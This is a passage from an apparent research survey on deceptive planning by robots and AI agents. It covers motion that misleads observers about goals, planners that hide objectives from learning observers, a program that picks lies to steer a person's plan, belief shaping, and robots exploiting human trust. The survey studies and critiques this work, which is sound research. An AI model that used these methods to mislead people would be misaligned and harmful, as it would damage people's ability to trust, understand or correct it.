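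In the two-goal layouts, 67% of the novices' deceptive paths exaggerated the movement towards the decoy, and many of these circled it before leaving. Another 14% switched between the goals, about 5% were ambiguous, and 7% went straight to the decoy and then on to the true goal. These percentages come from a small number of people, who said they varied their approach partly to try something new.

In the animator's main path, the disc first lined up with the decoy, then moved towards it and turned away just before arriving. He also drew a more elaborate version that stayed ambiguous for most of the way, but thought it less deceptive because viewers would hold the false belief for less time and with less confidence. The planner's objective ranks the strategies the same way, but the planner cannot make the disc line up with the decoy or hover.

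To see whether people do the same, Dragan and colleagues asked six people to reach deceptively for objects on a table and recorded them with motion capture. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object and swerved just before touching it, much as the planner's robot arm does. One first lined up a hand with the wrong object, and another relied mostly on the torso. The sixth reached for the wrong object in an ordinary way and explained that, in a game, exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious. The formula does not account for this strategy because its modelled observer never considers that the robot might be trying to deceive.

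### Whether viewers believe the movement

The next experiment compared the planner's exaggerating path with the novices' hovering path, the animator's main path and a straight line. Each of 234 people watched one video that stopped early, midway or late in the movement, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line.

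Late in the movement, the planner's path lost its advantage, and 65% of viewers identified the true goal. The planner produces smooth curves, so its path starts turning sooner than the professional animator's. Across all three stopping points, the two paths deceived viewers about equally well, although the test for equivalence narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = .07). The hovering path, an amateur's idea, was the most effective near the end, which suggests that the planner's objective leaves out something people use when they judge intentions.

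Another 313 people each watched a video of one of the planner's three strategies, stopped at one of six points. Exaggerating paths deceived the most people, as the formula had predicted. Ambiguous paths came second and switching paths third, and every difference was significant. The formula underestimated how deceptive the exaggerating and ambiguous paths would be and overestimated the switching one, perhaps because of where the videos stopped.

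When the robot took an ambiguous path, many viewers were unsure of its goal, as intended, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one side while it was moving straight up the middle. A robot designed only to keep people uncertain can therefore still give some of them false beliefs. This weakens the case for treating ambiguity as the milder option, since a designer can't count on viewers to suspend judgment.

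The planner also worked on a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Dragan and colleagues recruited 120 people online to guess which bottle the arm was reaching for, based on either a deceptive or a direct reach seen up to one of three points. The deceptive reach misled far more of them. Those it misled reasoned much as the formula assumes, remarking that the first part of the movement would have been inefficient if the arm had been reaching for the other bottle. When the arm began to turn towards its true goal, some suggested that the robot was just finding the right angle for its hand. A few viewers guessed correctly from the beginning, but their reasons rested on mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

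### What people think of a robot that tricked them

Participants in the earlier studies had only watched the robot. In the sixth study, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds, one for each bottle, and then deceptively in the round that counted.

Afterwards, seven of the 12 thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm (one said it "had to stretch its arm out"). The split matters for the ethics of such systems because people who don't notice a deception can't object to it or become more careful. It also shows how little people can infer about intent from the movement alone, since all 12 had seen the same kind of trick.

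Players rated the robot before and after the deceptive round. Afterwards, they rated it a better adversary and trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, but this increase was no longer significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. The rating for intelligence rose by 0.75 on a seven-point scale, which wasn't significant (*p* = .11), although the article's discussion lists it among the significant increases. One player still trusted the robot because it had broken no rules. Others accepted that it had played fairly, but said they now knew it could trick them.

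The study had 12 players and no group that played an honest third round, so it can't separate the effect of deception from other effects, such as that of losing the game. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that found a similar pattern, using a robot arm built to imitate street vendors who repeatedly snatch an ice cream away before handing it over. Each of the 90 participants in the analysis experienced a plain handover and a teasing one, in random order. They found the teasing more enjoyable and engaging, but rated the robot as less reliable, less ethical, less benevolent and less safe.

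The loss of trust was large, even though the deception was harmless and brief. The length of the routine did not significantly affect how people rated the teasing, and people who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who failed. The comparison with Dragan's game isn't exact, because the ice-cream robot also kept moving an object out of people's reach, which might make a robot seem unreliable even without deception. Neither study shows how long the distrust lasts. Surveys address more directly what people say they would accept from a deceptive machine.

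### What happens when the robot repeats the trick

If a robot always heads for the decoy first, an observer with two options only has to pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues treat this as a game. In each round the robot either shows its true goal by moving legibly or shows the decoy by exaggerating, and the person either believes the movement or doesn't. The person scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the robot gets the opposite:

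| Person's score | Robot shows its true goal | Robot shows the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Person believes the movement | 1 | −1 |
| Person disbelieves the movement | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the robot shows the decoy with probability *p*. A person who believes it gains (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and one who disbelieves it gains 2*p* − 1. The person should therefore always believe the robot if *p* is below one half and always disbelieve it if *p* is above one half. At one half, both choices average zero, so the person can't exploit the robot's behavior. The robot's best long-run strategy is therefore to show its real goal half the time, at random.

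They tested this on 51 people, each of whom watched six rounds of a disc moving towards one of two goals. The video paused halfway so that viewers could guess the goal, then continued, so they learned the true goal every time. One group saw only exaggerating paths and another only ambiguous ones. The third group saw a deceptive path first, before they had any reason for suspicion. Their later rounds switched unpredictably between deceptive and legible paths.

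In the first round, exaggerating paths deceived everyone, while the ambiguous path deceived about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path deceived significantly more people than the exaggerating one. Over all six rounds, the ambiguous strategy succeeded about half the time, which was not significantly different from exaggeration, and the mixture did better than both.

The mixture succeeded partly because of the randomly chosen sequence of rounds. Four of the six rounds were deceptive (the first, second, fourth and sixth), so anyone who kept believing the robot would be wrong four times. Viewers mostly kept believing it, apparently because the two honest rounds had restored its credibility. Dragan and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear over a longer series, with people eventually guessing correctly about half the time. Even so, honest behavior in some rounds made the deception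 in others more effective. A record of truthful movements is therefore weak evidence that a robot isn't deceiving anyone, unless the observer knows what objective the robot was following.

The formula for inferring goals doesn't account for any of this learning. Its observer treats each movement as the first, and the robot copes with suspicion only because the game adds a second layer of planning. Later planners often keep this simple observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which coordinates several robots, still assumes a passive observer who expects each robot to take the best path. Yammanuru and colleagues also use a fixed observer, and they measure success with the same formula that generates their paths, so their results don't show whether a person would be fooled. They acknowledge that an observer who repeatedly sees the same deceptive movement may learn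 to recognise it, and that the robot would then need a model of the observer that changes too.

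## Hiding a goal under uncertainty and from observers who learn

The robots in the last section always end up where they steer, but a drone in gusty wind or a van in traffic may not. Researchers usually plan for such cases with a Markov decision process. This model lists the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the cost or reward of each step. Since the agent can't know in advance which states it will pass through, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities for several actions) for every state.

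A *deceptive* Markov decision process adds an observer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, build on a proposal by Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu, who let the reward for a step depend partly on what the observer believes at that moment. A typical reward would be

(1 − ω) × (ordinary reward for the step) + ω × (deceptiveness of the behavior so far)

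where ω is between 0 and 1. At ω = 0 the agent is an ordinary planner. Setting ω is awkward because the two terms come in different units. The second term also needs a model of how the observer draws conclusions, and if this model is wrong, the policy that maximises the total may not deceive anyone.

### Showing a false goal and hiding the true one

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardiña (2017) distinguished two ways a path can deceive, using terms from the military theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. *Simulation* shows something false, as when a robot approaches the wrong door. *Dissimulation* hides something true, as when the robot follows a route that suits several doors equally well. The exaggerating paths in the last section are simulation, and the ambiguous paths are dissimulation.

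They also introduced the *last deceptive point*, the last place on a path where the observer still thinks some other goal is at least as likely as the real one. How late this point can come depends on the layout. Take an observer who starts with even odds and compares how far the agent still has to go to each goal with how far it had to go at the start. Let the real goal and the decoy be *D* apart, at distances *c*_real and *c*_decoy from the start. An agent at distance *x* from the real goal is at least *D* − *x* from the decoy, so the real goal must look likelier whenever *x* − *c*_real is less than (*D* − *x*) − *c*_decoy. This is the same as

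*x* < (*D* + *c*_real − *c*_decoy) / 2

In the last section's example, both goals were 10 units from the start and about 8.4 units apart. Once the robot is within about 4.2 units of its real goal, no detour can make the decoy look as likely as the real one. Masters and Sardiña conclude that inside this radius the agent should stop trying to deceive and go straight to its goal.

### Finding the most misleading policy

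Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, extended both kinds of deception to environments where actions can have uncertain results. Their planner needs the real goal, the list of possible goals and a model of the observer. The model follows the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond what one knows. For each goal, the observer expects a policy that minimises the expected total of

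*c*(*s*, *a*) − α*H*(π(*s*, ·))

and reaches the goal whenever that is possible. Here *c* is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, *H* is the entropy (randomness) of the agent's choice in that state, and α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. As in Dragan's formula, only the starting point and the present state end up affecting the probabilities, so the planner can work them all out before the agent sets off.

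In the earlier example, where the robot's detour was 2 units too long for its real goal, the observer judges that excess relative to α. The observer gives the real goal a probability of 12% when α = 1 and about 45% when α = 10. At high α, the observer expects nearly random movement, so a detour can't mislead them. In one test grid, the planner took the shortest path instead of a deceptive one once α reached 20.

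For exaggeration, each step in state *s* costs

1 + *P*(real goal | *s*) − *P*(likeliest decoy | *s*)

The cost is 1 if the observer thinks the real goal and a single decoy are equally likely, and 0.24 if it puts the real goal at 12% and the decoy at 88%. For ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals. Another setting lowers the cost of states far from the start, which leads to longer detours.

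The planner then solves a linear program, a type of problem for which standard software can find the best overall solution. The unknowns *x*(*s*, *a*) are the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The program minimises the total deception cost, Σ *g*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*), where *g* is the step cost just described, including its discount for distance. The agent must leave every state as often as it enters it, and must reach its real goal with the highest probability the environment allows. A second linear program finds the quickest of the equally deceptive policies, since the agent could otherwise loiter wherever the step cost is zero.

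Savas and colleagues tested the planner on a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with probability at least 0.8, it took a shortest route. When the limit was 40 minutes, it crossed towards the decoy first.

They also ran two studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, 320 people each saw part of a path on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The paths came from the new planner, Dragan's method of gradually bending a path, the simple rule of visiting a decoy first, or a planner that took the shortest route. The new planner caused wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as Dragan's method. The decoy rule also did significantly better than those two, and Savas and colleagues report no advantage for the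 new planner over the decoy rule. Puzzlingly, the printed test statistics fit an analysis of 240 people and three methods, not 320 and four.

The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The new planner did significantly better than the decoy-first rule, but this is a weak result because the rule's path in this layout was the same as the shortest route. Wrong guesses and confidence did not differ significantly between the new planner and Dragan's method. The new planner did better than Dragan's method only when participants also named a second most likely goal and were counted as fooled if both answers were wrong.

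Neither grid study tested deception under uncertainty, because the agent always moved exactly as intended. The evidence for deception under uncertainty comes from the Manhattan simulation, which had no human observers. The grid studies also used only exaggerated paths.

### Hiding a learned objective

The planner of Savas and colleagues needs to know the transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn from the rewards it receives by trial and error. The result is a table or function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on. Their agent learns one *Q* for its real goal and one for each bogus goal. At every step it then works out how much the path so far has fallen short of the best behavior for goal *i*:

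Δᵢ = Σ [*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − maxₐ′ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*′)]

For each goal i, Δᵢ is 0 if the path is perfect for that goal and negative otherwise. The agent assumes that an observer's probability for each goal is proportional to exp(Δᵢ) times any prior probability.

In the *ambiguity model*, the agent picks the action that leaves these probabilities with the highest entropy. If one action would leave three goals at 40%, 30% and 30%, and another would leave them at 80%, 10% and 10%, the agent picks the first because its entropy is 1.57 bits rather than 0.92. It considers only actions that don't move it away from the real goal. It also stops counting bogus goals that the next step would move away from, because trying to keep every goal plausible makes it zigzag.

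The *irrationality model* instead mixes the real *Q* with a bonus for behavior that would be a poor choice for every goal. An observer who assumes the agent is rational can then infer little about its goal.

Liu and colleagues first tested both models on a simulated observer that assumed the agent was honest. They subtracted the probability the observer gave the real goal from the probability it gave the likeliest wrong goal, then averaged the result over the path. Honest agents scored −0.24, ambiguous agents −0.16, and irrational agents −0.13 or −0.009 depending on the strength of the bonus. The last three scores all differed significantly from the honest agents' score, but every average was negative, so the observer mostly leaned towards the real goal. The strongest irrational agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as necessary.

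Liu and colleagues then showed paths to 69 people on Mechanical Turk, after telling them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person judged 38 partial paths, cut off at 25, 50 or 75% of their length. People were less accurate than the simulated observer overall, even when the agent was honest. After the first quarter of a path, they did little better than guessing. The deceptive agents lowered accuracy further, more clearly with five possible goals than with three. With three goals, people who had seen 75% of the path were better at identifying the ambiguous agent's goal than the honest agent's. The difference was less than 3 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

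By the same score, even the honest agent looked deceptive to people early on. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected a decoy. Guessing could also produce this result, because the score is the highest probability a person gives to any other goal minus the probability they give to the real one. Someone who assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to three goals at random would average (−0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = +0.1, even if no one had misled them. A positive score from people is therefore weaker evidence of deception than the same score from an algorithm.

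### Telling people about the deception

Since all 69 participants had been warned, the study can't show whether the warning helped. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) compared participants who were warned with participants who weren't. Its planner controls a team of agents that must split up among several places, and the observer tries to predict the split. In the test, there were three possible goals, and the planner sent half the team to one and half to another.

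The planner first works out how an observer would expect the team to behave for each possible division. To exaggerate, it looks for behavior that is statistically far from what the observer expects for the real division and close to what they expect for a decoy. In effect, each action earns a bonus of

log(probability under the decoy policy / probability under the real policy)

If the observer would expect an action 60% of the time from a team following the decoy policy and 20% of the time from one following the real policy, that action is worth log 3, or about 1.1. To be ambiguous, the team instead minimizes its largest distance from any of the expected behaviors. After five deceptive steps on a 10 × 10 grid, the team takes the shortest route to its real goals.

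Chen and colleagues recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept data from 317. Half learned beforehand that the study was about deception, and the others learned only afterwards. Each person saw sample paths from one kind of policy at five stages, tried to name the two goals, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A fully correct answer earned points equal to the confidence rating, a half-correct answer earned half that, and a wrong answer lost the full amount.

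Both deceptive policies lowered the average score, especially before step 16, and exaggeration lowered it more than ambiguity. This agrees with Dragan's results for single robots. The warning made no consistent difference. With about 40 people in each condition and no significance tests reported for these comparisons, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about possible deception is enough to protect them. A general warning may not help much if people don't know which movements to distrust.

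People also scored better when an honest team was heading for nearby goals than for distant ones. The same happened with mirror-image maps and 315 participants, which rules out a preference for one side of the screen. Chen and colleagues see a bias towards nearby goals, but also point out that the paths to the distant goals came closer to the last deceptive point, so those paths may simply have been harder to read.

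### Observers who learn between encounters

In Dragan's earlier repeated game, people stopped believing a trick after seeing it several times. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, tried to prevent this by varying the trick over 20 rounds. Their simulated robot could take exaggerating, switching, ambiguous or direct paths, and the three deceptive types also had versions that doubled back to the other target at the last moment. They included the direct path because people who have seen several exaggerated paths may distrust an honest one. Each time the robot used a type of path, the algorithm shifted some of that type's probability to types used less often. This made repeats rarer than random choice would, while keeping the order hard to predict.

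Ayub and colleagues tested sixty people aged 18 to 25, half with a robot using this algorithm and half with one that chose at random. Participants moved a slider towards the target they expected. The paper reports that the adaptive robot kept deceiving people over repeated rounds and was better at it than the random one. The main measure was the slider's average distance from the real target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who left the slider in the middle would score 0.5, so a high score can come from people who were undecided as well as from people who expected the wrong target.

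In that study only the human could learn. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, let both sides adapt, using a neural network as the observer. They first trained the network on shortest paths. It then played 400 rounds, on grids of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 cells with five possible goals:

1. The agent travels to its real goal.
2. The observer sees the first 40 to 60% of the path and gives each goal a probability.
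3. The agent learns these probabilities and adjusts its policy.
4. The observer learns the whole path and the real goal, and adjusts its network.

Earlier planners did worse as the rounds went on. The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues deceived the observer well at first, but its path hardly changed between rounds, so the observer learned to associate that path with the real goal.

An agent that adjusted after every round also did worse over time, because it tuned its policy to the observer it had just faced, and the observer had changed by the next round. Cao and colleagues added a slower adjustment every two rounds, which changes the starting point for the faster ones so that they lead to a policy that works in later rounds. Their agent kept the probability the observer assigned to its real goal lowest throughout, but took slightly longer paths. In a variant where pirates chased the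 agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely, all the agents were caught more often as the observer improved, but theirs was caught least often.

Cao and colleagues explain the advantage with a proof that the slower adjustment accounts for how the observer will learn. But the proof relies on second-order terms, which the program they ran omitted through an approximation to save computing time. The experiments therefore show that the method works in these grids, but don't establish that the proof explains why.

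The set-up also favors the agent by showing it the observer's exact probabilities after each round. The driver of a cash truck, one of the paper's examples, wouldn't get this information from a robber. No people took part. The observer was a network that made a small update after each of 400 paths, whereas Dragan's viewers had changed their guesses within six rounds, so we can't infer from these results how soon a person would catch on.

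### Observers with limited attention

Observers may also overlook a large but unexpected change because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) built a game around this in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*. A defender moves along the top row of an 11 × 11 grid while an attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can check the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, but not both, with a sensor that is right 70% of the time.

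The defender assumes that the attacker will play the standard equilibrium strategy, the best one against an opponent who sees everything. On that assumption, it updates its beliefs and chooses the sensor that most reduces its uncertainty about states where its decision matters. An attacker playing that strategy makes no early sideways moves, because the defender would have time to follow, so the defender rarely checks for them. When it does check and the sensor correctly shows the attacker near the edge, the defender largely treats the reading as noise.

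The deceptive attacker uses what it knows of the defender's beliefs to predict the defender's next move, then picks its own best response. Over 1,000 simulated games, the defender's average score was −0.958 against the strategy it expected, close to the −0.894 it could have achieved with perfect information. Against the deceptive attacker, the average fell to −2.876. The score is the negative of the final distance between the two, with a small discount for time, so the deceptive attacker got through about three cells from the defender instead of one. The attacker also gained from deception in 100 randomly generated games, whichever method the defender used to choose among its limited sensors.

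This attacker looks only one step ahead, so it exploits a mistaken belief once there is one but doesn't plan to create it. Karabag and colleagues give a small example in which deception helps the attacker only if it is willing to go without immediate gain. The one-step planner behaves as expected in this example, while a two-step planner would deceive. The deception is therefore less deliberate than that of the goal-hiding planners, though the false belief still serves the attacker's objective.

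The defender in these games is also a program whose assumption about the attacker never changes. A human guard might start to doubt that assumption after several surprising readings in a row, but nobody has tested this planner against a human.

### The limits of grids and online studies

*Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation* (Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on simulated observers. The researchers adapted three of Dragan's movement strategies to a simulated hospital robot with three deliveries to make. Each of 160 people watched five videos, one for each planning method, and tried to name the giver, recipient and item for every delivery.

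| How the robot planned | Viewers who recognised no delivery |
|---|---|
| Added pointless stops | 75.0% |
| Never took two steps in a row for the same delivery | 74.4% |
| Favored steps that served several deliveries | 69.4% |
| Took the most efficient plan, with no attempt to hide anything | 67.5% |
| Finished each delivery before starting the next | 44.4% |

None of the three hiding strategies differed significantly from ordinary efficient planning in how many deliveries people recognised. An efficient robot already combines errands, which makes it confusing to watch. The result doesn't show that the planners of Savas and colleagues or Liu and colleagues fail, because those hide a single destination by other methods. Two thirds of viewers also recognised nothing even under the efficient plan, so hiding had little room to lower recognition further. Still, the result undermines an assumption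 behind much of this work, that people would work out the goal if the agent didn't hide it.

In grid experiments, observers also see the whole map from above, with the possible goals marked, and can only guess. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor sees it from one side and may not know its possible goals, but can follow it, block its way or ask where it is going.

The online participants also had little to lose. Liu and colleagues paid theirs four dollars for about 12 minutes' work, and acknowledge that this is a poor stand-in for situations where missing a deception would be disastrous. A guard protecting a convoy might watch more closely and might use software to predict the destination. The software could matter more than the closer watching, since even a simple program predicted destinations from the paths better than people did.

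## Choosing messages and actions for their effect on a person's plan

In the cases so far, the agent had its own plan and misled people about its reasons or its destination. Sometimes an agent needs a person to do something. It can then look for a belief that would make the action sensible to that person, and get them to hold it whether or not it is true.

### Getting someone to plan for you

*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004) describes a program that chooses lies for their effect on a person's plan. In the paper's example, Danielle's car has broken down and she is walking to a gas station to phone for help. A serial killer passing by tells her that the station's phone is out of order and offers her the phone in his house. Danielle wants to get her car towed, while the killer's *ulterior goal* is to get her into the house. He can't ask for that openly, so he gives her information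 that will lead her to plan to go there herself.

The program needs the true state of the world, the ulterior goals and a model of the person it targets. The model covers her goals, the actions she could take, what she knows for certain, what she believes but would give up if told otherwise, and what she would notice in each situation.

1. It looks for a *candidate plan* that would seem to the target to achieve her own goals and would achieve the ulterior goals along the way. The plan may rely on false facts, which become lies the deceiver has to tell.
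2. It works out when the target would discover each lie, either by seeing the truth or by trying an action that depends on the lie. She mustn't discover any of them until the ulterior goals have been achieved.
3. It looks for *competing plans*, which would serve her goals just as cheaply without achieving the ulterior ones. For each of these, it denies a fact that the plan depends on, as long as she won't catch this lie too early either.
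4. If it can't rule out a competing plan, it revises the candidate. Otherwise it outputs a list of statements to tell her.

Danielle's candidate plan has two steps, walking to the house and phoning. Walking to the station and phoning also takes two steps, so the program has to rule that plan out. It outputs one true statement (there is a phone in the house) and two false ones (the phone in the house works, and the one at the station doesn't).

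Like the search for false explanations, step 3 tests whether a plan is the best one available in somebody's model. Here the plan is the listener's, and it doesn't have to work. In Christian's second example, the target wants to take a key to a certain room, and the deceiver wants her to bring it to a different one. The program invents a doorway between the two rooms. The target picks up the key, enters the room the deceiver chose and finds no doorway, but she has already brought the key where the deceiver wanted it.

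Christian was mainly interested in generating stories, where characters often lie to each other. His program relies on a separate process to decide which lies the target would believe. It also assumes that she plans perfectly, but it uses a fast planner that can miss short plans, so she may find a plan that it missed. The more she knows for certain, the more competing plans she has and the fewer facts the deceiver can deny, and if she knows enough, no set of lies will work.

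### Belief shaping

Teammates who share a goal can use the same method that Christian's deceiver uses on a target with different goals. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give another case from the earthquake-damaged building, where two rescuers are searching the same floor. One of them doesn't know where her teammate is going next. She falsely tells him that a certain area has already been explored and is clear. He rules that area out and heads for the right-hand side of the building, leaving the upper half to her. This one message saves them from negotiating who searches where over a poor radio link.

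Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this *belief shaping*. The robot plans a change in the person's mental state, instead of in the physical environment, in order to get the behavior it wants. The calculation can be sketched as choosing the message *m* that maximises

*V*(robot's plan, the person's best plan after hearing *m*) − cost of sending *m*

where *V* is the value of the two plans to the team. Whether *m* is true doesn't enter into it. If the area really had been clear, the same calculation would have produced an honest and useful report.

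The case for the lie is weaker than it looks. "You take the right, I'll take the top" is about as short and would divide the work the same way, unless the teammate objected. The lie saves only the time it would take to hear his objections, and he might have had good ones. It also makes the team's search less reliable, because if the sender is injured before she reaches the area she called clear, her teammate has no reason to look there. A planner that scores only the expected course of events will miss this risk.

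### Stigmergy

The rescuers can also influence each other without sending a message. In another scenario, one of them needs to get into the left block but has no key to the door. She blocks her teammate's path on the right so that he has to use the locked door instead, then goes through it herself once he has opened it. His new route is less efficient, and he doesn't know that she arranged it.

Coordinating through changes to the environment is called *stigmergy*. Chakraborti and Kambhampati trace this example back to a friendlier technique, "planning for serendipity", in which a robot helps a teammate who isn't expecting it. Both techniques predict how a physical change will affect the other person's plan. Asking the teammate to come through the door would lead to the same two routes, so a planner that minimises the team's total cost only compares the cost of asking with the cost of building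 the barrier. It gives no value to the teammate's chance to refuse.

This scenario is a borderline case of deception because the path really is blocked. The teammate has a false belief only if he mistakes the barrier for earthquake damage, and that belief matters only if he would otherwise clear the barrier or complain. If he couldn't move it anyway, the trick works even if he knows who built it, in which case he has been manipulated but not deceived.

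### Plans that look exactly as expected

An agent can also mislead someone by doing what they expect. Suppose the commander of the hospital robot knows about the blocked corridor and expects the robot to go through the office instead. Someone else has told the robot to photograph papers there, so it takes the expected route and photographs them on the way. The commander wrongly believes that the robot is only making a delivery, although it has said nothing false and made no misleading movement.

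The penalty *w* for unexpected moves, which makes a cooperative robot easier to understand, also makes such plans easy to find, because the robot only has to apply it while planning for both the delivery and the hidden goal. With a high enough *w*, the robot will pass up a quicker way of getting the photographs if that would look odd. An honest robot uses the same penalty and differs only in its goal, which the commander can't see. Kambhampati notes a similar overlap in his group's work, where one framework produces both behavior that is easy to interpret and behavior that is deliberately hard to interpret. The photographing robot's behavior is easy to interpret, but the commander's interpretation leaves out the hidden goal.

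Someone with access to the planner could check whether the deception is deliberate by setting *w* to zero. If the route changes, the robot was taking a less efficient route to maintain a false belief; otherwise, its innocent appearance is a coincidence. The commander can't run this check by watching the robot, and the goal-inference formulas in the previous sections wouldn't help her because they compare only the goals that the observer has thought of.

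### Exploiting trust in a robot's actions

People who expect a robot to act efficiently may infer from its actions both where it is going and how much it tries to avoid effort. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyses how a robot that knows this could exploit it. The paper models the interaction as a game in which the human and the robot act simultaneously at each step and receive separate rewards. The robot's reward depends on a number θ_r, such as the size of its penalty for effort, and the human's depends on θ_h. The robot knows both numbers, but the human knows only θ_h and has to infer θ_r from the robot's actions.

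The robot's best behavior depends on how it models the human. Losey and Sadigh compare four models:

- In the *Nash* model, the human already knows θ_r. The two play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone.
- In the *optimistic* model, the robot can convince the human of any value of θ_r it likes.
- In the *Bayesian* model, the human is uncertain but fully rational, and realises that the robot takes her beliefs into account.
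- In the *trusting* model, the human learns from the robot's actions but assumes it is playing the Nash strategy, with no attempt to influence her.

In Losey and Sadigh's worked example, a human and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. At the end, each gets a reward of 1 for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Carrying *u* plates in a round reduces the robot's reward by θ_r*u*² and the human's by θ_h*u*², where θ_r = 0.2 and θ_h = 0.25. For someone with effort coefficient θ, a second plate adds 1 to the reward and subtracts a further 3θ, so it is worth carrying if θ is below 1/3. Both values are below 1/3, and Losey and Sadigh assume that in this case the robot carries the plates.

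| Robot's model of the human | Plates the robot carries | Plates the human carries | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian, human very unsure of θ_r | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, human very unsure of θ_r | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian, human expects a low θ_r | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
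| Trusting, human expects a low θ_r | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot tricks a trusting human by bringing only one plate in the first round. She reasons that a robot with θ_r below 1/3 would have brought two, so θ_r must be between 1/3 and 1. She has ruled out the true value, 0.2, and carries two plates herself to help.

A rational human knows that the robot might be bringing only one plate to influence her. Bringing one plate and leaving the rest to her gives the robot a reward of 3 − θ_r, while carrying everything gives it 4 − 8θ_r, so the trick is better for the robot whenever θ_r is above 1/7. She can therefore infer from the single plate only that θ_r is between 1/7 and 1, which includes the true value. If she expected a low value to begin with, this doesn't change her mind, and the robot has to carry all the plates. If she was very unsure, she still carries two plates,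 so being rational doesn't always protect her from the trick.

When the trick works, the robot gains 0.4 compared with the Nash outcome and the human loses 2. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. Unlike the rescuers' lie, this trick can't be justified as being for the good of the team.

The robot finds misleading actions by treating the human's belief as part of the state of the world. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action affects both the table and the belief. Nobody has to add a reward for deception, because the misleading action follows from the robot's objective and the assumption that the human is trusting. A designer can therefore build this behavior by accident more easily than a false explanation, which requires removing a rule.

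### When misleading actions help the human

The trusting model can also leave the human better off. Losey and Sadigh simulated a human and a robot pushing a table towards a goal, each wanting to get it there with little effort of their own. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way. The simulated human concluded that the robot put a high value on saving effort, and took over. Both did better by their own objectives than when the robot used the Nash or optimistic model.

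Losey and Sadigh say that this misled the human into thinking the robot didn't care about the goal. But in the simulation, θ_r was typically about 5 and the human's first estimate of it was about 0.1, so the pull moved the estimate towards the truth, at least at first. The pull also worked only if the human learned from it. When simulated humans didn't, it was wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than with either of the other two models.

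They then tested the idea on 10 volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart while a virtual robot applied forces too. In five trials, the robot always helped to balance the pole. In the other five, it followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model and pushed the pole off balance at the start. The robot's objective included getting the human more involved, which could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients may come to rely too much on a robot's help.

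People spent significantly more time at the controls with the unbalancing robot, but the pole stayed upright for significantly less time. On seven-point scales, they felt about as sure as before that they understood what the robot was trying to do (5.05, compared with 5.45), but their rating of how much it shared the aim of keeping the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people.

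This is suggestive, but the second rating combines answers to two statements, one of which was that the robot had a different objective from the participant. That statement was partly true, since the robot's objective also included getting the human to do more of the work. The extra effort doesn't show that a false belief was responsible either, because a falling pole needs more correction whatever people think of the robot.

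### Working around a person's mistakes

In Losey and Sadigh's work, the human is mistaken about the robot. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) analyses a human who is instead mistaken about the world. The AI and the human have the same reward but different models of how likely each action is to lead to each result, and only the AI's model is correct. For example, the driver of a partly automated car may overestimate the risk of an accident in the fast lanes and override the AI, which takes some effort. The AI commits to a policy first, and the human responds with what is best according to her own model.

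Let an *informed* AI be one that knows the human's model and a *naive* AI be one that assumes she shares its own. The values they can achieve are ordered as follows:

ideal joint policy ≥ informed AI's best policy ≥ naive AI's policy

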